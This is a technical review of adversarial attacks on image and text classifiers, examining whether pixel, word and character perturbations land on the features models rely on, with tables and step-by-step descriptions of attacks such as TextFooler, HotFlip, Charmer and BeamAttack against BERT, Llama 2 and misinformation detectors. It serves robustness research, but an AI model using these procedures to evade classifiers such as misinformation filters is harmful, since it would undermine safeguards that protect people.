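The match under the l2 budget is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, because Wang and colleagues measured how useful a region was to the attack, not how much it contributed to the original prediction. An efficient l2 attack should make larger changes where they help it more, so we would expect this match regardless of what the model relied on for its original prediction.

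They also divided each perturbation into components by grouping neighbouring changed pixels that interact strongly. The interaction of a group is its Shapley value when it acts as a single unit, minus the sum of its pixels' separate Shapley values. A positive interaction means that the pixels have more effect together than their separate values suggest.

| Model | Components mainly on the object, ordinary training | Components mainly on the object, adversarial training |
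|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56–64% | 81–90% |
| ResNet-34 | 66–69% | 79–86% |
| ResNet-50 | 61–63% | 85–89% |

Adversarial training was thus associated with a clear shift towards the object. The percentages are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues cropped the images around the object, so even randomly placed components would often fall on it. They also counted components rather than measuring the amount of change. They found that the components did not match recognisable parts of the object.

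### Patterns in perturbations averaged over many networks

The perturbation for a single network usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the noise hides recognisable features. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they made ten slightly different copies, used every copy to attack 270 networks, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations so that differences between networks would largely cancel out.

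The averaged perturbations often showed the outline of the object. People who saw only an averaged perturbation chose the photograph's correct label 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, identified 38–56% of the averaged perturbations but only 4.5–5.5% of those made for a single network.

When the attacks could produce any wrong label, the perturbation usually resembled the original object with its light and dark areas reversed. Targeted attacks more often added features of the target object. The reversed patterns are more direct evidence that changes fall on the pixels the model relies on, because they lower the contrast of the features that identify the original object.

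To test whether location mattered, Menn and colleagues split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. They made every change to a colour value the same size, about five brightness steps, and tested four networks.

| Changes added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| On the background only | 60.6–69.0% |
| On the object only | 32.2–37.0% |

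The changes on the object did far more damage than those on the background, even though the object generally covered less of the image. All the changes had the same size, so a few large changes on the object cannot explain the difference.

But the experiment sets every change to the same size, so it tests where changes have the most effect, not where an attack makes the largest changes. The averaging also keeps what the networks have in common and may remove weaknesses specific to one network, which an ordinary attack can exploit. Changes confined to the background still lowered accuracy by 13–21 points.

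### Changes outside the influential regions

A targeted attack must raise the target label's score as well as lower the true label's, and the best pixels for raising it may lie outside the regions that support the true label. Xu and colleagues (2019) separate these two roles by removing the perturbation from one square of the image at a time. The changes in a square mainly promote the target label if removing them lowers its score by more than twice as much as it raises the true label's score. They mainly suppress the true label if the rise is more than twice the fall.

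The suppressing changes tended to fall on the regions that supported the true label in the original photograph. The promoting changes matched the regions that supported the target label in the attacked image. Their locations varied with the target, so making a model label a photograph of a dog "acoustic guitar" takes different promoting changes from making it choose "desktop computer". *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which clustered changes replace key regions of the original object with features of the target.

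When Xu and colleagues restricted an attack to the regions that support the true label, it needed a much larger perturbation. In one example, which changes the label from "flatworm" to "knot", the largest l2 norm in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Removing the changes that had the least effect on the original and target labels instead left far fewer changed pixels without a larger perturbation. This suggests that a heat map for the original label identifies only some of the places where changes help the attack most.

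An attack can make a feature with little influence more influential if the model's score is nonlinear, but not if it is linear, because a linear score gives each feature a fixed weight. For example, suppose the score is f = 2x₁ − 5 · max(0, x₂ − 0.6) and the label is positive whenever f is above 0. At x = (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1. The second feature has a gradient of 0, and setting it to 0 doesn't change the score, so both the gradient and the leave-one-out score rank it as irrelevant.

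Yet the smallest l1 attack changes only x₂. Raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.3 flips the label, whereas lowering x₁ by 0.5, to its minimum of 0, only brings the score down to 0. At x₂ = 0.81, the gradient for x₂ has a size of 5, compared with 2 for x₁, and undoing the change restores the label. The attack is therefore completely misaligned with the original input's attributions but aligned with those of the attacked input.

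This is possible only if the budget is large enough. With a cap of 0.1 on each change, x₂ can rise only to 0.6, which has no effect, so the attack gains only by lowering x₁. All else being equal, small changes should therefore agree better with the original gradient than large ones. Attacks that turn a pixel black or white are much more able to make it influential than attacks limited to a few brightness steps.

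Some attacks fix the location of their changes without regard to the pixels' influence. XSPA, from 2026, changes only pixels on two diagonal lines, and LaVAN, which Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg introduced in 2018, uses a visible patch of noise away from the main object. If such an attack succeeds, it did not need to change the most influential pixels of the original image. But its success does not show where an attack without a fixed location would make its changes.

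A model may also rely on pixels outside the object. The clustered attack in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* usually covers the object, but in one photograph of a killer whale it changed the trainer instead. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate killer whales with their trainers, who often appear beside them in the training photographs. If so, the attack may still have changed influential pixels.

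## Do word substitutions fall on the most influential words, and do they need to?

Word substitutions tend to fall on words with high influence scores, mainly because most attacks rank words by influence and edit them in that order. When researchers removed the ranking but let the attacks keep editing, success rates usually fell only slightly, while the number of changed words rose. Most of this evidence comes from BERT, a language model from 2018, and from classifiers of a similar age or older. These models are tiny by current standards, so the older results are mainly of historical interest.

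### How a typical word attack works

TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a standard example. It needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, and it works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and give it an influence score. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest, and drop stop words, such as "the" and "none".
2. Take the first word on the list and collect up to 50 of its closest synonyms from an embedding designed to place synonyms near each other.
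3. Discard any synonym that is a different part of speech, or that changes the meaning of the sentence too much according to a separate language model.
4. Try the remaining synonyms on the classifier. If any of them flips the label, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise make the substitution that lowers the classifier's confidence the most, if any does, and go on to the next word.

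The influence score is the leave-one-out score, unless deleting the word changes the label. In that case, the attack also adds the rise in the classifier's confidence in the new label. For example, suppose a classifier with two labels is 90% confident that a review is positive. If deleting one word lowers this to 60%, that word's score is 0.3. If deleting another word lowers it to 40%, the label flips and confidence in the negative label rises from 10% to 60%, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The added term ranks words higher when deleting them flips the label.

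TextFooler's ranking directs its edits toward influential words, so an overlap between those edits and leave-one-out scores is not independent evidence that substitutions fall on such words. The overlap is imperfect because the attack skips influential words that are stop words or have no permitted substitute. In one news story, it could not replace "cybersecurity" because the word was missing from its vocabulary.

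### What happens without the ranking

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by choosing words at random instead, while keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher after the random attack than after the ranked one on each of three datasets. So when the share of changed words is fixed, the choice of words affects how well an attack works.

The ranking matters much less if the attack can keep changing words. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) let each attack continue until the label flipped or no words were left. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order, on Yelp reviews and one-sentence film reviews. They also attacked BERT on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They took substitutes from a word embedding, the thesaurus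 WordNet, and HowNet, a database that links words through shared units of meaning. This made 15 comparisons in total.

The table gives the success rates of attacks on BERT for the two review tasks. The third column is for attacks that rank words by deletion score. The fourth is for a rule called PWWS, which multiplies the effect of masking a word by the effect of its best substitute. The last is for a greedy search, which tries every permitted substitution of every word at each step and makes the best one.

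| Reviews and source of substitutes | Random order | Deletion score | PWWS | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embedding | 29.9% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 72.3% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 53.9% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| Film, embedding | 17.6% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| Film, HowNet | 48.8% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| Film, WordNet | 53.4% | 54.0% | 58.2% | 59.4% |

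Ranking by deletion score beat a random order in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but the median advantage was only 1.7 percentage points. The largest was 19.6 points, for BERT on Yelp reviews with HowNet. One possible reason is that the attack also had to keep the whole text similar to the original. Each unhelpful edit uses up some of the permitted difference, so a poor order can leave too little room for the edits that would have worked, much as a limit on the number of edits would.

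Ranking words by gradient size was occasionally worse than using a random order. On SNLI with HowNet, the attack succeeded on 68.4% of examples with gradient ranking, compared with 82.6% with a random order.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, removed more of the search. They randomised the order of the words, and in some attacks the choice of substitute too. They tested each attack under strict rules on meaning and grammar, and again with no such rules. These are their results for BERT on one-sentence film reviews:

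| Attack | Success, strict rules | Words changed | Queries | Success, no rules | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 9.6% | 35 | 100% | 9.2% | 1,112 |
| Deletion ranking, best substitute | 17.0% | 11.7% | 30 | 99.8% | 16.4% | 148 |
| Random order, best substitute | 16.8% | 12.9% | 13 | 99.6% | 20.2% | 173 |
| Random order, random substitute | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5 | 68.3% | 50.6% | 12 |
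| The same, with repeated passes | 17.3% | 13.9% | 15 | 98.7% | 37.5% | 16 |

Under the strict rules, replacing the ranking with a random order lowered the attack's success rate by 0.2 points. It also cut the number of queries (runs of the classifier) by more than half, because the attack no longer had to delete each word to score it.

This is mostly because the strict rules leave little choice. A substitute must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and Berger and colleagues calculated that the average word in the embedding has only 0.72 such neighbours. Most words have none, and the rest have two or three on average. An attack can try nearly every option, whatever order it searches in, so where the edits fall depends largely on which words have synonyms.

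Without the rules, both orders succeeded on almost every review, so the number of words changed is a fairer comparison. Ranked order changed 16.4% of the words and random order changed 20.2%, or about 3.3 and 4 words in a 20-word review. On SNLI, ranked order changed 6.6% and random order 8.7%. Ranking therefore reduced the number of edits by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

An attack that tries words in random order can still end up changing an influential one, because it may continue until it reaches one. The query counts allow a rough check. At 50 substitutes per word, 173 queries cover only three or four words. If only one word out of 20 could flip the label, the attack would have to try about ten words on average to find it, or five or six if half of the words were stop words and it skipped them. So in this setting, more than one word in a review can probably flip the label. But without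 rules on meaning, some of the substitutes could change what the review says.

An attack would have to succeed without changing any influential words to show that changing them is unnecessary. None of these three experiments imposed that condition, and none measured how much of the change fell on the most influential tenth of the words.

### Choosing words by the effect of their substitutes

Greedy search tests the substitutes themselves, so it accounts for how replaceable a word is as well as how influential it is. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, it beat deletion ranking in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 3.6 points. PWWS also beat deletion ranking every time, by a median of 2.4 points. Both margins are larger than deletion ranking's 1.7-point gain over a random order.

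The difference is clearer in the number of edits. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, with substitutes from the embedding, greedy search changed 3.4% of BERT's input words and deletion ranking changed 6.9%. In a 150-word review, that is about five words compared with ten. With HowNet, the figures were 2.5% and 5.1%. About half of the edits from an influence ranking are therefore avoidable, which is evidence against the idea that the most influential words are the best ones to change.

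*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Its attack, CLARE, masks part of the text, uses a language model to fill the gap, and chooses positions by how much the new text lowers the classifier's confidence. When limited to replacing words, CLARE fooled BERT on 66.7% of news stories. BERTAttack, which chooses positions without considering the substitutes, fooled it on 63.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to this difference, but the two attacks also use different language models to propose words.

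Another weakness of a fixed ranking is that it scores each word separately. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* that editing the first and third words on the list may flip a label even if editing the first three in order does not. This can happen if the second edit partly cancels the effect of the others. Their attack keeps the best combinations so far and tries adding different words to them, instead of always adding the next word on the list.

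An attack can also rank words by something other than their influence on the current text. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, trained a simple model on earlier attack attempts to predict which words tend to appear in successful attacks, then ranked the words of each new text by the model's coefficients. The table compares this method with TextFooler on IMDB film reviews.

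| Ranking rule | BERT's accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's deletion score | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Success in earlier attacks | 12.1% | 8.7% | 430 |

The attack was slightly more effective with the learned ranking, but it changed over 40% more words. As with a random order, an attack can succeed without scoring each text's words by influence, but it tends to make more edits. This test doesn't fully separate the learned ranking from influence, since words that often appear in successful attacks may also be influential.

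The main advantage of ranking words by influence is speed. For BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet, deletion ranking used 238 queries per successful attack and greedy search used 1,480. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for ranking, but with the square of the length for greedy search. That explains why so many attacks rank words by influence even though it is not the best way to choose them.

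### What people do when they attack a classifier

People can attack a classifier without following a ranking rule. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 online workers tried to make RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, misclassify 170 film reviews by replacing individual words. The workers saw how the classifier's confidence changed after each attempt. They had to keep the meaning and grammar intact and submit at least 15 attempts per review.

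The human attackers succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, and a successful attack took them 10.9 queries on average. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews. The successful human attacks were also less valid than TextFooler's. Independent readers thought 58% of them kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, later analysed which words the workers had replaced. They used only the examples that had kept their sentiment, and measured each word's salience by how much the classifier's confidence changed without it. Attacks whose replaced words had a higher average salience were more likely to succeed, but the correlation was a modest 0.26, so salience accounts for about 7% of the variation in success. For individual attempts, the average salience of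 the replaced words had a correlation of only 0.12 with the resulting drop in confidence.

However, the interface coloured every word by its salience, although the workers could turn the colours off. Their choices are therefore not independent evidence that people naturally pick influential words. Mozes and colleagues could not tell whether the workers used the colours. They found almost no tendency to replace salient words first (the correlation between a word's salience and its place in the order of replacement was −0.05).

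The link between salience and success is more informative, because the colours could affect which words people chose but not how the classifier responded. But workers who paid attention to the colours may have been more careful or skilled in other ways.

In a warm-up task, the workers saw the same colours but did not have to preserve meaning or grammar, and they fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews. Success fell to 48.8% when they had to preserve both. Since they could see the salient words in both tasks, the difficulty was probably in finding acceptable replacements rather than in locating influential words.

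### How many words change

TextFooler's results on BERT show how the number of edits varies. The fourth column is approximate because it multiplies the share of words changed by the average length.

| Texts | Average length in words | Words changed | Approximate number | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 20 | 16.7% | 3 | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| News stories (AG News) | 43 | 22.0% | 9 | 94.2% → 12.5% |
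| Yelp reviews | 152 | 13.9% | 21 | 97.0% → 6.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 6.1% | 13 | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Articles in a fake-news dataset | 885 | 11.7% | 104 | 97.8% → 19.3% |

Longer texts do not consistently need a smaller share of their words changed, and the share also depends on the classifier. On the IMDB reviews, TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words, or seven to eight per review, when it attacked a convolutional network instead of BERT. As with pixels, these counts are upper limits on the edits needed, and the greedy search results suggest that many are well above the minimum.

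Changing one word or phrase is often enough to change a classifier's label. In an example from Yang and colleagues, replacing "New York" with "Empire State" in a news story about executives' pay changed the label from business to science and technology. The classifier was only 67% confident before the edit, so this label was easy to change.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent analysis. Its attack ranks words by influence, but it keeps several partly edited versions of the text at each step and continues with the most promising ones. It can also delete a word or leave a high-ranking word unchanged. The attack succeeded on 97% of the texts across five misinformation tasks, with three classifiers tested on each task.

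Roughly 36% of the 6,503 successful attacks substituted a single word. In the longest texts, news articles averaging 314 words, the attack changed 4.8% of the words, or about 15 per article. It generally changed a larger share of the words in shorter texts, and Fazla and colleagues conclude that perturbations have to be more concentrated in long documents.

Length does not fully explain the pattern, because the share was also low for fact-checking texts, which average 47 words, and higher for Twitter threads, which average 146. Fazla and colleagues describe news articles and fact-checking as the simpler tasks. A low share also does not necessarily mean few edits, since 15 words would be two thirds of a typical text in their propaganda dataset.

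### Which kinds of words change

When CLARE replaced words in AG News stories, 64% of the replacements were on nouns, 17% on adjectives and 7% on verbs. Almost half of its insertions were inside noun phrases. Li and colleagues suggest that a topic classifier relies heavily on characteristic nouns, which would mean the edits fell on influential words. This is plausible, but news stories contain many nouns, and without knowing what share of the editable words were nouns, we can't tell whether CLARE replaced them disproportionately often. Parts of speech are also a poor substitute for attributions, because some nouns in a story will influence the classifier far more than others.

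For sentiment classifiers, one might expect attacks to target words like "great" and "awful". Mozes and colleagues checked this with a dictionary of words that carry sentiment:

| Attack on film reviews | Replaced words that carry sentiment |
|---|---|
| Human workers | 22.9% |
| SememePSO | 21.8% |
| TextFooler | 19.8% |
| Genetic | 19.7% |
| BAE | 16.5% |

At least three quarters of the replaced words were therefore not in the dictionary of sentiment words. The genetic attack selects words by how many synonyms they have, not by influence, yet its share of sentiment words was almost identical to TextFooler's. By this crude measure, ranking words by influence did not produce more edits to words that a person would consider important for sentiment.

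Attacks that rank words in similar ways also differed in where they made their edits. TextFooler and BAE both order words by their effect on the classifier, but TextFooler's edits were more common at the beginning and end of a review, while BAE's were spread evenly. The two attacks find substitutes in different ways, so some of the difference may come from which words each attack can replace.

The new words may matter more than the ones they replace. Fazla and colleagues found that the attack added "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, presumably because the classifiers had learned to associate these words with reliable or unreliable texts.

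Many of these edits also changed the meaning. One attack replaced the last word of the claim "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" with "pants". Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the attacks preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier, which is a harder target than the others. Results from such attacks show which edits can flip a label, but they may not show which words an attack would change if it had to preserve the meaning.

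### Edits to prompts for larger models

Large language models can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (Ye, Ou and colleagues, 2023) ran over a million queries on ChatGPT, LLaMA and OPT and found that minor errors in the input could cause unexpected answers. Rephrasing questions without changing their meaning altered ChatGPT's accuracy by 3.2% on average. These results concern early models and show only that small edits can matter. They don't establish whether the edits have to fall on influential words.

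*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly on ModelScope, a model that generates video from a written prompt. The study edited one word of each prompt, either the first or the most important, and measured how far the match between the video and the original prompt fell from its starting score of 81.1 points. The most important word was the one whose deletion lowered the match the most.

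| Edit | Drop at the first word | Drop at the most important word |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a random word | 4.0 | 21.6 |
| Delete | 2.4 | 21.8 |
| Swap with another word | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Insert a new word | 25.1 | 23.3 |

Replacing or deleting a word had a large effect only at the important position. For deletion, this is partly true by definition, because the same kind of deletion was used to identify the important word. The result for replacement is more informative, but replacement caused almost the same drop as deletion, so the random replacements seem to have done damage mainly by removing the original word. A synonym would keep much of that word's meaning, so this experiment does not show that synonym substitutions depend on influence to the same extent.

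The first word is also a weak baseline, because most of the example prompts in the paper begin with "a", as in "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris", and deleting an article would rarely change a video much. The table does not show how the effect of an edit varies across words of intermediate importance.

Insertion followed a different pattern. Adding a word at the start of the prompt lowered the match slightly more than adding one next to the most important word, and adding one in the middle, at the end or at a random position still lowered it by 20 to 22 points. In one example with another video model, adding "diffuser" before a description of a cyclist racing through a city removed both the cyclist and the bicycle from the video. Every original word remained in the prompt, so the attack changed the video without altering any influential word.

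## How many character edits does an attack need, and where do they fall?

One or two character edits are usually enough to change the label that BERT gives a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack called Charmer that succeeded on 97–100% of texts in five datasets, with an average edit distance below 2 on four of them. At least on film reviews, a few typos do far more damage in influential words than elsewhere. But the main attacks all use some measure of influence to choose where to edit, so their edits fall on influential places largely by design.

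### What a typo does to the model's input

A model that reads whole words looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Most misspelled words are missing from it, so the model receives the same "unknown" marker whatever the typo was.

A model that reads characters builds its representation of each word from the letters, and changing one letter can move that representation a long way. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) changed "local" to "loral", and the nearest words to "loral" in one such model were "moral", "Moral" and "coral". They chose examples where the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so these may not be typical.

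BERT and most later language models read subword tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with whatever is left. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives an example of what a single typo can do:

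1. The vocabulary contains "boston", so the model receives one token and looks up the embedding it learned for that word.
2. The vocabulary does not contain "bosfon", so the tokenizer splits it into "bo", "sf" and "on".
3. The model looks up three embeddings for these fragments. None of them is the embedding for "boston".

Five of the six letters are unchanged, but the model no longer receives the word's original embedding. It can recover the word only by combining the fragments or using the surrounding text. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) argues that combining fragments doesn't work well, giving the example of "natuee", which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". Some fragments are also rare. In *LiteToken* (2026), the typo "asssembly" produces the token "sembly", which a model may have seen too rarely in training to interpret well.

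How sparse a character attack looks therefore depends on whether we count characters or tokens. The change to "boston" alters one of six characters but replaces the word's only token. For the model, this is more like substituting a word than slightly changing a pixel.

Some typos change the tokens much less. For example, the tokenizer splits "robustnesss" into "robust", "ness" and "s", which keeps the original pieces and adds one. *TokSuite* (2025) finds that tokenizers tend to be more vulnerable to typos when they keep words whole than when they use smaller pieces, because a single typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments.

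*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) compared four kinds of input on one-sentence film reviews. The attack could swap, delete, insert or mistype letters inside a word, but it did not change the first or last letter, and it skipped stop words and words with fewer than four letters.

| What the model reads | Accuracy before | After one edit | After two edits |
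|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The models that received only characters or subword tokens lost the most accuracy, even though they still receive parts of a misspelled word when a whole-word model receives only "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues explain that nearly every typo in a given word has the same effect on a whole-word model, whereas each typo gives the other models a different input. An attack on those models therefore has many more chances to find a typo that works.

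Their one-edit attack tried every permitted edit, so no single edit within these rules can make BERT misclassify the 45.8% of reviews that it still classified correctly. This is a stronger result than a failed search usually gives.

### How many edits Charmer needs

Charmer is less restricted and can insert, delete or replace characters anywhere in the text, using any character that appears in the dataset, including punctuation. The table compares it with DeepWordBug, an older attack, on BERT. Charmer could make up to 20 edits in a news story and 10 in the other texts.

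| Texts | Charmer's success rate | Average edit distance | DeepWordBug's success rate | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 100% | 1.5 | 81.4% | 3.7 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI-m) | 100% | 1.1 | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 97.0% | 1.6 | 65.7% | 1.6 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 97.7% | 1.9 | 71.6% | 4.5 |
| News stories (AG News) | 98.5% | 3.7 | 60.5% | 11.8 |

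Charmer still succeeded on 64% of the film reviews when allowed only one edit. A faster version attacked the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 and succeeded on 94–97% of texts in three datasets, using 1.7–2.6 edits on average. As with pixels and words, these averages are upper limits on the number of edits needed.

### How three attacks choose the place

HotFlip uses gradients to choose the place and the new character together. The input to a character model has an entry for every possible character at every position, with a 1 for the character that is there and 0 for the rest. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If J is the model's loss, the estimated rise is

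∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible replacement in the text. HotFlip keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each step and recomputes the gradients as it goes. It measures influence as the expected gain from a particular edit. Like the first-order formula for word substitutions, this gain depends on the new character as well as the original one.

Against a character-based news classifier, HotFlip changed an average of 4.2% of the characters, or roughly ten in a 240-character story. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from world news to science and technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues also adapted the method to whole words. Under strict rules for preserving meaning, it could fool a film-review classifier on only 2% of reviews by changing one or two words.

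DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, chooses which words to edit separately from how to edit them. It ranks words by influence and then makes a random typo in each, starting with the most influential, so it targets influential words by design. One of its four scoring methods replaces a word with the "unknown" marker and records how far the model's confidence falls.

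For a model that reads whole words, that score is exactly the effect of a typo, unless the typo spells another word. An attack can almost always misspell an influential word, even one that has no useful synonym. The best single typo against such a model therefore falls, by definition, on the word with the highest score. This does not hold exactly for models that read characters or subword tokens, because the effect also depends on which typo the attack makes.

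Charmer scores places in the text instead of words. A text of l characters has 2l + 1 places for an edit, counting each character and each gap before, between and after them, so "Hello" has 11. The attack works as follows:

1. Put a space at each place in turn, or delete the character if it is already a space, and record the model's loss.
2. Keep the 20 places with the highest loss.
3. Try every permitted character at those places, as well as deletion, and make the edit that raises the loss most.
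4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, score all the places in the edited text again.

The film reviews have an average of 214 places to make an edit and an alphabet of 55 characters. Charmer therefore tests about 1,300 versions of a review per edit, compared with about 12,000 if it tried every possible edit. Charmer uses influence to choose where to edit too, but it measures the effect of a trial edit, which may differ from how much a word contributed to the original prediction.

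The faster version of Charmer edits only the highest-scoring place at each step. Against BERT, its average edit distance was 1.7 on film reviews and 4.9 on news stories, compared with 1.5 and 3.7 for the full version. As with words, the highest-scoring place is not always the best one to change.

### Do the edits have to fall on influential words?

All three attacks favour influential places, so tests that put the same kinds of typo in different places are more informative. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) made keyboard typos in film reviews, in either the words with the largest gradients, those with the smallest, or random words. The table gives BERT's accuracy, which was 92.9% without typos.

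| Maximum number of typos | Largest gradient | Random words | Smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

When the attack could make only a few typos, its effect depended heavily on how influential the altered words were. A single typo in the most influential word caused a drop of 24 percentage points, compared with about one point in the least influential word. This is some of the clearest evidence for alignment in text, because the attack used the same kinds of typos in each case and tried several in each word.

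The figures for many typos are harder to interpret. The attack recalculated the gradients after each typo, and Sun and colleagues explain that it eventually kept choosing words that already contained typos, where further changes did not help. Random typos reached new words and became more effective than the attack at seven typos. The attack on the least influential words may have had the same problem, so the last column does not prove that ten well-placed typos in unimportant words would be harmless.

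The pattern was also weaker when BERT answered questions about a passage. Sun and colleagues added a single typo to each question. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 80.4% to 23.6% with a typo in the most influential word, 35.6% with one in a random word, and 41.8% with one in the least influential word. Typos in influential words did the most damage, but a typo in the least influential word still cut the share of correct answers by almost half, perhaps because questions are short and few of their words are unimportant.

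Gao and colleagues compared four influence scores with random choice as ways to decide where to edit, across eight datasets and with up to 30 edits allowed. On a whole-word model, edits placed by the influence scores reduced accuracy by 44–68% of its original value on average, and randomly placed edits reduced it by 7%. On a character model, the reductions were 11–49% with the influence scores and 11% with random choice. The worst score there used only the text up to each character and did no better than random choice.

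The gap between random and ranked edits on the whole-word model may be exaggerated. Stories in the AG News dataset averaged 41 words, so 30 edits would misspell nearly three quarters of a typical story. Any two sets of 30 words from such a story share at least 19. Yet random edits lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while edits guided by the best ranking lowered it to 21.3%. The choice of words alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

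An attack can also do well with a rough estimate of words' influence, without scoring each word. *FastWordBug* (Goodman, Lv and Wang, 2020) ranks sentences by influence, then picks words whose part of speech tended to be influential in other texts. Altering 10% of the words in film reviews this way cut a convolutional classifier's accuracy from 87% to 13%. With the same kinds of typo, accuracy fell only to 34% when the words were chosen using DeepWordBug's ranking.

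Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested how well Charmer preselects places to edit, using BERT and one edit per film review. They varied the number of places from 1 to 70, and at every number the preselected places worked much better than the same number of random ones. Going beyond 20 places added little. Since 20 is about 9% of the places in an average review, most of the useful single edits seem to lie within roughly the top tenth of places as ranked by Charmer.

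This resembles a high top-tenth share, but the ranking is based on an attack. If inserting a space at some position works well as an attack, inserting another character there often does too, presumably because either edit breaks up the same token. The model may still not have relied on that position for its original prediction.

### Position in the sentence

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also mapped where in each text Charmer's edits fell. They found that edits were not clearly concentrated in any region of the film reviews or the two sets of sentence pairs, but were more common near the beginning in news stories and QNLI. They suggest this is because most of the news stories begin with a headline, which the classifier may rely on heavily.

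Edits can be spread evenly over positions and still align perfectly with influence. For example, in ten reviews of ten words each, the most influential word could come first in one review, second in the next, and so on. An attack that always edits the most influential word would then put 10% of its edits at each position, so the map would be flat, but its top-tenth share would be 100%. An attack that always edits the first word would put all its edits at one position on the map but have a top-tenth share of only 10%.

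Charmer's map therefore can't show whether its edits fall on influential words, since that would require an attribution for each text. In one review, the attack changed "charming", which seems an obvious target, to "%harming". In another, it flipped the label by changing the director's name from "nolan" to "no$an", although the review also contained words like "hope" and "inventive". This edit isn't necessarily misaligned, since the name could also have influenced the classifier.

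Charmer's most common edits were insertions of punctuation marks and other symbols. An insertion leaves every original character in place, so it is unclear which feature changed. Replacing a space is also ambiguous because one edit can affect two words, as when the attack turned "a campaign" into "a2campaign".

### One word or many?

Nobody appears to have measured whether multiple character edits fall in one word or several when an attack's rules allow either. On most of Charmer's datasets the question rarely arises, because one edit is often enough. Other attacks allow only one edit per word. Pruthi and colleagues require the second edit to be in a different word, and DeepWordBug makes one edit in each word on its list. The version in TextAttack, a library of text attacks, also includes a rule against changing a word twice.

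The best placement of edits should depend on whether the model takes whole words, subword tokens or characters as input. In a whole-word model, a second typo in the same word normally has no effect because the first already made the word "unknown", so the edits should be spread across different words. With characters or subword tokens, a second typo in the same word changes the input again and could help the attack.

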